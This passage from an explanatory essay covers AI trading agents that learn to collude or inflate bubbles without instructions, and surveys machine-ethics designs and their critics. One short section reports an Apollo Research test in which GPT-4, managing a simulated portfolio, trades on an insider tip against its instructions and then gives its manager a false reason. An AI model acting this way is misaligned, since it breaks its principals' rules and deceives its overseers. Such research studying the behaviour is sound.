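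Good luck has only a temporary effect. If random sellers push the price down by $10, the speculator makes $56 and its estimate rises to 36. It so keeps buying 4 units, and later rounds bring the estimate back down. The program therefore corrects estimates that are too high but may never correct those that are too low. This bias is strongest for large trades because random price movements affect them more. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity" and the first route "artificial intelligence".

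The two routes respond differently to changes in the market, which is good evidence that they are separate. Less random trading strengthens the first and weakens the second. Giving future profits more weight strengthens the first but has little effect on the second. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues also found that profits from the first route come mainly from the information-insensitive investors, while profits from the second come mainly from the noise traders.

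Goldstein reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs colluded when random trading was low or high, but not when it was moderate. A plausible reason is that a moderate amount hides cheating without causing enough unlucky losses to teach the programs to avoid large trades. A regulator therefore could not count on breaking up such a cartel by making prices harder to read. This might stop the programs from punishing cheating, but going too far could make them needlessly cautious about large trades instead.

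Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because to collude is to make a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say that their programs had no agreement or intent. His objection to the word is fair, especially for the second route, in which each program is wrong about what is profitable. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead. The speculators must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. Other investors lose the same amount under any name, but the difference between the routes matters for the remedy. A program that learned better would avoid the second route, whereas the first probably requires programs that learn fairly well.

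### Bubbles that nobody planned

The same researchers next found a more serious harm than holding back. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulated speculators with an added planning module, which estimates how a trade now will affect later opportunities. The market also contains feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

In the pattern Goldstein describes, the asset's true value rises and the speculators buy so heavily that the price overshoots it. The feedback traders then buy too. The speculators sell to them at inflated prices, and the price falls back to the true value. The programs can do the same in reverse after bad news. The basic Q-learning programs, which only react to past results, did not behave this way.

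Coordinating a bubble is harder than holding back. Once the price is high, each speculator would do best to sell before the others, and if a bubble fails to form because one of them didn't join in, the rest have little opportunity to punish it. The planning programs solved both problems with a more elaborate version of the price trigger, again without communicating. Dou reports that they settled on these destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. This is close to the second level of Wellman's scale, but with real purchases instead of false orders. It also suggests that an agent with more foresight can do more harm if its reward stays the same.

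### Would it happen in a real market?

Goldstein thinks these results should carry over to real markets more easily than results from experiments on people do. A person may behave differently in a laboratory, but he argues that AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". He is right that a Q-learning program can't change its behaviour because it is being studied. But a program that behaves identically in both places can still get different results, because the market around it is different.

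The simulated market is much simpler than a real one. Every speculator knows the asset's exact value, whereas real traders have different and often mistaken estimates. The rules and the mix of traders never change, and all the speculators use the same algorithm with identical settings. Dou and colleagues say that using the same algorithm helps the programs to collude but isn't essential, and that real firms may end up with similar systems because they build on the same models. They also argue that no firm would want to switch to a better algorithm, since its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. That seems doubtful, because trading firms already spend heavily to be a fraction of a second faster than their rivals, even though this race, which Wellman also describes, reduces profits in much the same way.

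Learning also takes a long time. Yang (2025), in slides discussing the paper under the same title, notes that it studies how the programs behave once their learning has stabilised. A program that distinguishes 30 levels of the last price, 10 of the last value, 10 of the current value and 15 trade sizes has 30 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 45,000 estimates to learn. If each needs 1,000 trials, the program needs at least 45 million rounds. At one round a second during New York trading hours, that would take more than seven years, and the market would change several times before the program finished. At 1,000 rounds a second, it would take about two trading days. The paper's example of a suitable asset is an option or futures contract close to expiry, and a contract that expires daily would supply only one round a day.

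Firms could shorten this by training their agents in a simulator first. An agent trained against copies of itself might enter the market already inclined to hold back. The experiments with identical programs don't show whether it would continue to do so among unfamiliar competitors.

Nobody outside the firms can say how common such agents are, because, as Goldstein acknowledges, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI, but neither fact shows that rival agents are learning from one another's prices. They also cite Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, who said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but they offer no market data to support him. In an earlier version of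 their paper, they describe the study as qualitative and a proof of concept, which fits the evidence better than Goldstein's claim. The experiments show that trading agents can learn to collude or manipulate prices without instructions, but not how often they do.

### A language model with an inside tip

Unlike a Q-learning program, which has no written rules, a language-model agent can be given a written rule and break it. In 2023 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. The model's instructions made clear that the company disapproved of insider trading, which is trading on important information that the public doesn't have. The model then received messages that pressed it to improve its results, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. In most runs the model bought the shares, and it usually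 gave its manager a false reason for the purchase.

GPT-4 is now an old model and this was one invented scenario, so the test is weak evidence about the agents people use to trade today. It does show a way of doing harm that differs from learned collusion. Nobody had rewarded the model for illegal trades, and its instructions covered the situation it was in. The model also wrote out its reasoning before it acted, so the researchers could compare that reasoning with its later explanation. A Q-learning program leaves investigators only a table of numbers to examine.

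### Laws that look for intent

That difference matters because much of the law on market abuse depends on the trader's intent. In the American definitions that Wellman quotes, manipulation is "intentional conduct designed to deceive investors", and spoofing is bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before anyone accepts. A prosecutor can look for evidence of Coscia's intent in how he set up his orders. But a learning agent may discover the same pattern when its owner has asked only for profit, and the agent has no intentions that a court would recognise.

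Rules against collusion have a similar gap. Regulators usually look for communication or a shared plan because, as Goldstein explains, people find it very hard to sustain a cartel without talking to each other. The simulated speculators colluded through prices alone. Even among people, collusion in finance can be hard to distinguish from legitimate communication, which traders also need.

A law that depends on intent could also protect people who do mean harm. In *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Wellman says he expects deliberate manipulators to use AI. One of them could choose a reward likely to produce manipulation, let the agent learn, and leave no incriminating instruction behind.

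Goldstein wants regulators to change their approach for markets that contain algorithms, though he doesn't set out new rules. The obvious alternative is to judge conduct by its effects. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation already does this in part, because an order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal, whatever the trader intended. Collusion is harder to judge this way. Dou and colleagues could calculate Δ because they designed the market and knew what competitive speculators would earn. A regulator who sees high profits in a real market can't easily tell whether the firms are holding back from competing or are just good at trading.

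Changing how the market works would avoid the question of intent. Wellman suggests replacing continuous trading with auctions held once a second, in which orders stay hidden until they are matched. This should make spoofing much less effective, because other traders couldn't see the false orders and react to them. Such auctions would be less effective against a cartel that relies on prices, since all the speculators would still see the price at the end of each auction. More competition would help against such a cartel, because in the simulations having more speculators weakened both kinds of collusion.

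Wellman also proposes public arbitrage agents that search for opportunities but never trade, to warn regulators of what private agents may be finding. His team reproduced spoofing in simulations partly to learn what it looks like in market data, so that regulators could detect it. To use either method against learning agents, regulators would also need to know which orders came from them. Firms in the European Union already keep records for each order, and could add whether the program behind it learns and what it is rewarded for.

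## Can a robot judge the consequences of its own actions?

The simulated trading programs harmed other investors because their reward did not account for those investors. Allen and colleagues proposed a machine that selects its actions according to the harm they may cause. This would address the problem directly, but few engineers have tried the idea on a physical robot. Winfield and colleagues reviewed the field and found only five experimental demonstrations, all in constrained laboratory settings.

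### Rules, examples or both

Wallach and Allen divide the possible designs into three kinds. In top-down design, engineers write down moral rules or principles and the machine applies them. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples of good and bad choices. Hybrid design combines the two.

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the best-known top-down rules. Under these laws, a robot must not injure people or let them come to harm. It must also obey orders and protect itself, so long as nobody gets hurt. Wallach and Allen worry mainly that such rules conflict and are too vague to settle the conflict. For example, a robot may have to choose between preventing grave harm to one person and preventing lesser harm to several, as Fisher, List and colleagues point out in *Engineering Moral Machines*, their report on a 2016 seminar.

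Scheutz explains why extra rules don't solve the problem. Suppose engineers give a robot a list of forbidden actions. In some situations it will then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so they add doing nothing to the list. Sooner or later the robot will be in a situation where every option is on the list. If it then takes the action it would ordinarily prefer, that action may not be the least harmful one.

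The roboticist Ronald Arkin used top-down design for his ethical governor, a component that checks a robot's proposed actions against written constraints and blocks any that break one. He designed it for armed military robots and took the constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It works much like the separate safety controller on a factory arm, but its rules are about whom the robot may attack, which is far harder to check than whether a gate is open. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) note that Arkin tested it in simulation. He and two colleagues later put a governor in a real robot that monitors conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. The robot can detect loud speech, a patient standing up to leave, and a request to take medicine, but it would not respond to a quiet threat. In one of its four test scenarios, it warns the adviser that the patient has reacted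 badly to a medicine before.

Bottom-up design avoids the need for a complete set of rules. Wallach and Allen worry that learning involves trial and error, and a robot's errors can hurt people. Fisher and colleagues add that the method needs many examples with agreed answers, and that a trained machine may be unable to explain its choices. Anderson and Anderson (2014) recount in *GenEth* that Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on the motives and consequences. His network judged short descriptions and did not control a robot.

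Wallach and Allen saw that hybrids are difficult to build because engineers have to make parts with different philosophies and different kinds of software work together. MedEthEx, the program mentioned earlier, is a simple hybrid. Its designers gave it three duties from medical ethics, and it learned from cases how to balance them.

### Simulating an action before taking it

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, built a top-down system with a rule about consequences. Its main component is a consequence engine, which simulates each action the robot could take and rules out or ranks them by the harm it predicts. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) explain the engine by imagining a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground.

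In this example, the engine first lists the robot's four possible next actions. It simulates each one from the current positions of the robot, the person and the hole to predict what will happen to the robot and the person. It then scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a slow collision scoring 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
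| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

Finally, the engine applies a rule to decide which actions to permit. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine permits the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it permits those least dangerous for the person. The robot's ordinary controller then chooses among the permitted actions. In the example, the only permitted action is moving ahead and right, so the robot bumps into the person to keep her out of the hole.

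Under this rule, even a small reduction in the danger to a person outweighs any danger to the robot. If the robot could lower the person's score from 4 to 3 by falling into the hole, it would do so. This priority is reasonable for a cheap robot, but may be a poor one if other people depend on the robot.

More seriously, the scores ignore probability, which engineers include when they calculate risk. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the person will notice the hole and stop. The expected danger of leaving her alone is then 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than the 4 for a collision. Bumping into her reduces the expected danger only if she has more than a 40 per cent chance of falling. The engine would bump into her anyway, because it predicts that she will keep walking in a straight line.

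### The rescue trials

The team tested the engine on an e-puck, a wheeled robot about 7 centimetres across. A second e-puck took the place of the person. The "hole" was a 60-centimetre square defined in software within an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. Only the rescuing robot had the hole's position, and the second robot drove straight towards the hole.

The engine ran every half-second. Its simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement in each run. It simulated 10 seconds for each action, which left time for about 30 actions. The engine therefore tested moves to 30 points on a grid around the hole and the robot's destination.

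With so many actions, the team replaced the hand-written danger scores with a formula. One part favoured moves towards the robot's destination. A stronger part, which applied only when the second robot was in imminent danger, favoured moves towards that robot. The engine predicted the danger itself, but the designers had already decided both that the robot should approach and how much a rescue counted against its own task. Scheutz shows why this balance is hard to set in general. A robot that finds a badly wounded person might call for help instead of carrying the person to hospital, because its designers gave too much weight to the energy that carrying uses.

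When the rescuing robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When a second robot was present, the rescuing robot changed course and cut across the second robot's path in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs. The second robot's own collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole, but a person looking at a phone might not turn away.

The team then added a third robot, so that two headed for the hole at once from the same distance. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs in *On internal models, part 2*. The rescuing robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In the failures it set off towards one robot, turned towards the other and reached neither in time, which Winfield calls dithering. It dithered because the engine started afresh every half-second with no record of its previous choice, and the two robots were in almost equal danger. Most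 of the successes depended on luck, such as one robot starting slightly earlier.

The team left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought it should come from ethicists instead of engineers. But the two were identical, so picking one at random and sticking with it would have been fair to both. The team's reason would have been a good one if the two had differed in some important way, for example if one had stood for a child. According to Winfield, there was clearly time to rescue one, so sticking with a random choice would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures. The engine could have kept the same target and still updated its route every half-second, which helps to correct errors in the simulation.

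These trials left out some of the hardest parts of a real rescue. Cameras around the arena tracked the robots, a laptop ran the simulations, and the engine could not respond to changes in the arena itself. The rescuing robot therefore never had to recognise a person or a hazard, which the Uber and Cruise cars failed to do. But the trials show that a simple robot can predict harm to another and act in time to prevent it, if it has accurate information about where everything is.

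### Accepting a refusal or calling a nurse

A simulation can predict whether someone will fall into a hole, but it can't show whether a robot is treating someone with respect. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield says it is much harder to work out how to build a robot with duty-based ethics. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have been trying to build one since the 2000s. They start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea that people have several duties, each applying unless a stronger one overrides it.

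The Andersons' main example is a patient who refuses medicine. A robot can accept the refusal or notify a nurse. They score each option on three duties: to avoid harming the patient, to benefit the patient, and to respect the patient's autonomy, or right to decide. The score is positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, work through a case in which the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable. Calling the nurse scores (0, 1, −2), because it does no harm, brings a small benefit and overrides the patient's wishes. Accepting the refusal scores (0, −1, 2). Subtracting the scores for accepting from those for calling gives

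(0, 1, −2) − (0, −1, 2) = (0, 2, −4)

so calling is better for the patient's comfort by 2 and worse for autonomy by 4. The Andersons take the correct answer from specialists in medical ethics, who would accept the refusal.

A program then looks for a rule that fits the answers to a number of such cases. According to Hooker and Kim, the program learned that a carer should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. In numbers, the rule could be that the robot calls the nurse if the difference is at least −2 for autonomy and either at least 1 for avoiding harm or at least 3 for benefit. In the table, a confused patient's refusal counts for half as much as a clear-headed one. The first row is Hooker and Kim's case, and the others are invented examples.

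| Effect of missing the dose | Patient's state | Harm, benefit, autonomy | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little discomfort | Clear-headed | 0, 2, −4 | Accepts the refusal |
| A little discomfort | Confused | 0, 2, −2 | Accepts the refusal |
| Some harm | Clear-headed | 2, 2, −4 | Accepts the refusal |
| Some harm | Confused | 2, 2, −2 | Calls the nurse |

Adding up the numbers would not reproduce these results, because the second and third rows both come to zero. Giving some duties more weight would fix this table, but the Andersons report a proof that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact in general, so they use thresholds.

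The third row is open to dispute. Accepting the refusal fits the usual principle that competent adults may refuse treatment. But telling a nurse is much less intrusive than giving someone a drug by force, and many families would want the robot to alert the nurse.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen first tested this method in MedEthEx. The program dealt with a single type of dilemma, with 18 possible combinations of the three duties, and needed only four training cases to produce a rule that covered the rest. The Andersons also put a learned rule on Nao, a small humanoid robot, to determine how often it should remind people to take their medicine and when it should notify someone in charge. In both systems, people have to supply the most important facts, such as how harmful a missed dose would be. Judging whether a patient is confused may be very hard for a robot.

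### Learning from ethicists' verdicts

The Andersons' later program, GenEth, starts without a fixed list of duties. An ethicist describes a case, says which of two actions is better, and lists the features that matter. GenEth works out the duties from these features and looks for a rule that fits all the cases so far. If two cases look identical but have opposite verdicts, it prompts the ethicist to name a difference between them. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* explains that the approach follows the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed generalising from judgements about particular cases, testing the result on new cases, and repeating the process.

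One of the Andersons' examples is a car that can take over from its driver. A simplified version has two duties, to keep the car in its lane and to respect the driver's autonomy. In the first case, a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car should not take over. Compared with taking over, leaving the driver in control scores the same on lane-keeping and 2 higher on autonomy, written (0, 2). GenEth begins with a rule that allows every choice, then tightens it until it excludes the opposite choice, taking over, which is (0, −2). Requiring an autonomy difference of at least −1 is enough.

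Next, a driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no reason, and the ethicist says the car should take over. The difference is now (2, −2), which the rule would reject. GenEth therefore adds an alternative condition and tightens the original one, so that one action is better than another if

lane ≥ 1, or both lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1

This rule fits both of the ethicist's choices and excludes their opposites. After six cases involving five duties, the rule had five alternative conditions. It allowed the car to stop a driver from speeding, for example, but not when the driver was taking a passenger to hospital.

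Six cases are not enough to make the rule safe. One of its conditions approves any action that does more to keep the car in its lane, whatever else happens. Another approves any action that does more to prevent imminent harm to people. If the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, the rule ranks swerving above staying in the lane and staying in the lane above swerving. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the rule is incomplete and expect more cases to refine it. GenEth would have to correct the rule if an ethicist entered this case, but somebody has to think of the case first, just as engineers have to think of a failure before they can include it in a fault tree.

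To test GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's, and the majority never disagreed with it. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment.

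This result is less impressive than it looks. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 responses, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also cases the program had learned from, which leaves only about 11 new ones. As each dilemma had two possible actions, guessing would have matched about half the answers. The test shows that a few agreed cases can produce a rule that ethicists mostly accept for similar cases, but not that a robot could score a new situation correctly by itself.

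### Objections to relying on intuition

Hooker and Kim object to using ethicists' intuitions at all. They cite experiments in which irrelevant details changed people's moral judgements, and argue that professional ethicists are probably no more reliable than anyone else. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, since it comes mostly from comparing ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour.

They also question how the Andersons score autonomy. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain 1 point of benefit, the harm to the manager's autonomy would have to score −10,001 to prevent this. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. It makes no sense for this score to depend on the number of shareholders. The objection is strong against a program that adds up everyone's scores, but weaker against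 the Andersons' rules, because a threshold can forbid an action however many people benefit. However, the Andersons' examples involve one patient or one driver, and give little guidance on how to score effects on a crowd.

The Andersons argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. When two other robots were heading for a hole, Winfield's robot had no rule for choosing which to save and sometimes let both reach it.

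As an alternative, Hooker and Kim derive rules from the reasons for an action. For example, stealing a watch because nobody is guarding it fails their test. If everyone did this, shops would lock their watches away and the theft would no longer be possible. They also use a more precise definition of autonomy, in which one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with that person's plan. If someone plans to cross the road when no cars are coming, pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not interfere with her plan. By the same reasoning, the robot that bumps someone away from a hole does not violate her autonomy, unless she meant to jump in.

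### Putting Kant into logic

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) develops a similar idea into a system of formal logic based on Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. The system takes an action and its purpose, assumes that everyone with that purpose acts in the same way, and checks whether the action would still achieve the purpose. If it wouldn't, the system forbids the action.

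In Olson's main example, Karli needs money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan with a false promise to repay. If everyone who needed money made false promises, Jan would not believe Karli and would not lend the money. The promise would then fail, so Karli must not make it. The system can reach this conclusion without being given a rule against lying, which is an advantage over most top-down designs, but someone has to supply background knowledge, such as the fact that people stop believing promises when everyone breaks them.

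Olson demonstrated the system with formal proofs for three cases from Kantian ethics, without using a robot. Its main weakness for robots is that it tests whether an action achieves its purpose, so it may miss accidental harm. For example, this test alone would allow a robot vacuum cleaner to knock over a vase while taking the shortest route to the dirt, because if every robot vacuum cleaner took the shortest route, they would all still collect the dirt.

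### Learning reasons as well as rewards

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) combines written logic with learning. The agent uses rewards, but it also has a separate component that works out its obligations from facts about its surroundings, and other components that make it meet those obligations while it does its job.

An agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. People walk about on the bridge and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent can also push someone in by colliding with them. At first it has no rule about rescuing people, so it continues with its delivery when someone is drowning. A "moral judge" then tells it that a person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds this as a rule. In the same way, it can learn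 that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push, and which rule takes priority if it can't follow both.

The agent can meet these two obligations by different methods. A filter can block any move that would push someone off the bridge, much as a safety controller stops a robot arm at its boundary. A rescue takes a series of moves, so the agent needs to learn how to carry one out. This division is sensible because engineers can check a filter more easily than a learned skill.

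Dargasz reports that in the first experiments the agent learned the rules and acted on them. But the moral judge was itself a program with fixed rules, so the experiments don't show how the agent would cope with people who disagree or change their minds. The simulated world also contains few morally relevant facts, whereas a delivery robot on a real street would first have to work out which facts were relevant.

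The thesis also discusses the objection that this approach neglects consequences and their probabilities. Suppose the agent has learned that rescuing people takes priority over not pushing them. It might push someone off the bridge to reach a person who is drowning. Dargasz suggests that this could be justified, but the person it pushed may also drown. Whether the push reduces harm depends on whether the agent has time to rescue both, which it can't work out from a fixed order of priority. A consequence engine could estimate this by simulating both rescues, if its predictions about the people and the water were good enough.

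## Is moral reasoning the wrong remedy?

Engineers have so far built ethical robots only as laboratory prototypes, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight researchers. Alan Winfield, one of the eight, agrees that society can do without such robots, but he calls the moratorium premature because no company had begun to develop them.

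### Safety without morality

Engineers have usually dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where people use them. A lawnmower has a guard over its blades, a lift door has a sensor that stops it closing on anyone, and chainsaws are kept out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that if artificial moral agents are meant to prevent harm, the goal is safety and the machines should be called "safe" rather than "moral". They add that calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

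The accidents described earlier mostly support this argument. Uber's car needed to keep a record of Elaine Herzberg's movements and brake sooner, and the Cruise taxi needed to stay where it was. Neither improvement requires a machine that can tell right from wrong.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish between working in a morally important setting and having a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, estimates from a caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives may depend on the estimate, but a human operator makes the decision. Fabio Fossa, another of the eight, replies that Corti is a poor test because it only advises. If the emergency service ran without operators, the program would have to make their moral decisions as well. Corti shows that a machine can be useful without a moral role, but not that every job can be split between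 a machine that advises and a person who decides.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, accept that a toaster only has to be safe. For them, the question is which machines should make moral decisions, in what settings and for what purposes. They describe three situations in which a safe machine may not be enough:

- Doing nothing allows harm. A robot designed only for safety won't push anyone into a river, but it won't rescue anyone either.
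- The machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot nurse would if there were too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment.

Even then, they would let the machine decide only where leaving the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

The Andersons give an example in which a robot looking after a child pushes him over to stop him running in front of a car. A rule against hurting the child would forbid the push. An airbag also hits someone to prevent a worse injury, but it needs only a sensor and a fixed rule. A machine needs something more like moral reasoning when its designers can't list in advance the situations that justify a small harm.

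In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2013), Yampolskiy rejects machine ethics altogether. He argues that a machine with human moral standards would sometimes behave immorally, as people do, and that nobody should accept this from a machine. He thinks engineers should instead make machines "inherently safe and law abiding", and that no machine should make a non-trivial moral judgement about people. In an interview with MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, he describes the goal of machine ethics as an "artificial ethicist".

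That goal is much more ambitious than building a robot that keeps someone out of a hole, and Moor also advises against building full ethical agents. Yampolskiy's rule is harder to apply to modest machines. If a patient refuses medicine, a care robot must either tell a nurse or not, and both choices affect the patient. The robot can avoid making a judgement only if somebody has already made it. Obeying the law can also require judgement, because laws often use terms such as "reasonable care" that a programmer can't turn into a measurement.

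### Keeping people away or in charge

The philosopher Peter Danielson reviewed Wallach and Allen's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He thinks they concentrated so much on autonomous machines that they neglected two alternatives, separation and human control.

His example of separation is the lift, which he compares to a robot train. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. This choice never arises with a lift because its shaft keeps people out of its way. His example of human control is surgical robots, which move as a surgeon directs them in real time. But human control can have drawbacks. When Los Angeles gave its rubbish lorries robotic arms, each driver had to operate a powerful machine without the colleague who might have watched over its use.

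Robbins has since developed the idea of separation under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, does its work inside a box, so it can't hit anyone as a humanoid robot at a sink might. Driverless cars would need special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people would then have to rely on human drivers everywhere else, which could cause more deaths than the zones prevented. They add that a person or an animal could still get into a zone.

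The factory deaths support the second objection, because people had gone inside the fence. Even lift shafts have people in them during repairs. But this is a reason for a better lockout or a sensor that stops the machine, not for moral reasoning. The first objection is stronger, because a car that can't use ordinary streets is much less useful.

Separation can also deal with unpredictability, which the 2006 argument for moral machines relied on. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Its designers may not be able to predict its next move, but this is harmless because it can only play Go. A care robot has to be near people to be useful, so its designers can't restrict it to the same extent.

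Danielson also doubts that machines need to decide as quickly as their makers may claim. A power grid may have to respond before anyone can intervene, but a program that collects personal data from websites can wait for approval. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A program that adds a feature to an app may also decide how long the app keeps users' data, without anyone noticing that this is an ethical choice. The paper advises software teams to settle in advance which choices the program must refer to a person, and to keep each set of changes small enough for someone to review. This seems practical because the program can wait, although a reviewer who approves everything provides little control.

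Another worry is that people who hand moral decisions to machines will get worse at making those decisions themselves. Formosa and Ryan reply that this depends on how many decisions people hand over, and that they would still get plenty of practice in the rest of their lives. That is probably true of people in general, but it is less reassuring about someone whose job is to step in when a machine fails, since they may get very little practice.

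### Turning a helpful robot against people

A robot that can predict what will hurt someone could use its predictions to cause harm. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how much of a robot's program would have to change for this to happen.

The experiment used two Nao robots, each 60 centimetres tall, in an arena with two "buttons" marked on the floor. The correct button counted as a reward and the other as a penalty. One robot stood in for a person and walked towards a button without any information about which was correct. The second robot, the assistant, received the correct answer and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button.

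About once a second, the assistant predicted where both robots would end up after each of these five actions. It assumed that the "person" would go wherever it pointed. It then gave each robot a score,

q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

where d is the robot's predicted distance from the wrong button, apparently in metres. A robot at the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant chose the action with the best result, but the three versions of its program used the scores differently.

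| Version | What it maximised | "Person" approaching correct button | "Person" approaching wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The "person's" score | Did nothing | Pointed to the correct button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself | Went to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the "person's" score | Pointed to the wrong button | Did nothing |

The versions differed by a single line of code, which for the aggressive robot added a minus sign. Sending the "person" to the correct button had scored almost 1, and sending them to the wrong one 0.08. The minus sign changed these scores to almost −1 and −0.08, so the wrong button now scored higher.

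The experiment shows that the same predictions can be used for opposite purposes. It doesn't show how easily an outsider could access the code, or how often real people would follow bad advice, since the robot standing in for a person was programmed to follow it. Vanderelst and Winfield ran each test only three times, although more runs would probably have changed little because both robots followed simple programs. The change to the code was small partly because the design put the robot's goal in one place. A robot whose behaviour came from millions of learned numbers might have no single line to edit, though someone could perhaps retrain it.

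Any machine becomes more dangerous if somebody tampers with it. A lawnmower without its guard can injure anyone who comes too close, but a reversed ethical robot is worse in one respect, because it searches for the action that will do the most harm. Vanderelst and Winfield expect this danger to grow as robots receive more information about people's weaknesses and preferences.

One possible defence is to make the robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and call for regulation. By 2018, Winfield was more pessimistic. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he says the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

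Engineers could also limit the damage by keeping the safety controls separate from the ethical ones. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, describes a wheelchair that usually drives itself but lets an impatient user take over, out of respect for the user's independence. In his design, safety always overrides the ethical decision, so the safety system takes control back if the user is about to hit something. If the two systems were truly separate, reversing the ethical part would not make the wheelchair run into people. This separation would help less with the aggressive Nao, which did harm by giving bad advice.

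### Whose judgement?

Even if nobody tampers with a robot, somebody has to choose its moral judgements. Yampolskiy argues that ethical norms differ so much that no code could satisfy everyone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and needs her car to escape from a violent partner, but the car won't start if the driver has been drinking. They also ask whether a robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine.

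Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary car with a breathalyser can't consider any of the ethical issues and just won't start. They would rather have a machine that could take the woman's situation into account. But the car would have to detect that she was in danger, and other drunk drivers could lie to it. An emergency override that also alerted the police might help her more reliably.

People also make moral decisions every day without universal agreement, as Formosa and Ryan point out. The two leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a machine's ethical settings. The Andersons would keep a person involved where the ethics is disputed. Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher who also contributed to the replies, would have the law specify what a car does in a dilemma, so that the car only has to work out the facts.

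Danielson suggests making the problem smaller by writing rules for one job at a time. Arkin, for instance, based his military governor on the laws of war, so he didn't need a complete theory of ethics. Rules for robots can also differ from rules for people. A soldier may have a right to use force in self-defence, but a robot doesn't, because it is expendable.

People disagree much less when the only aim is to avoid injury. Almost everyone agrees that a robot arm shouldn't crush a worker, but people may still disagree about how much money or time to spend on preventing an injury, or how much risk to move from one person to another. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking, for example, shifted some risk from people in the car to pedestrians. Limits on how hard a robot may press on someone's chest also involve a judgement about how much discomfort is acceptable. Engineers usually settle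 such questions in a written standard, which people can examine and challenge before anyone gets hurt. A rule learned from a few ethicists' verdicts should face at least as much scrutiny.

### Is machine ethics one idea?

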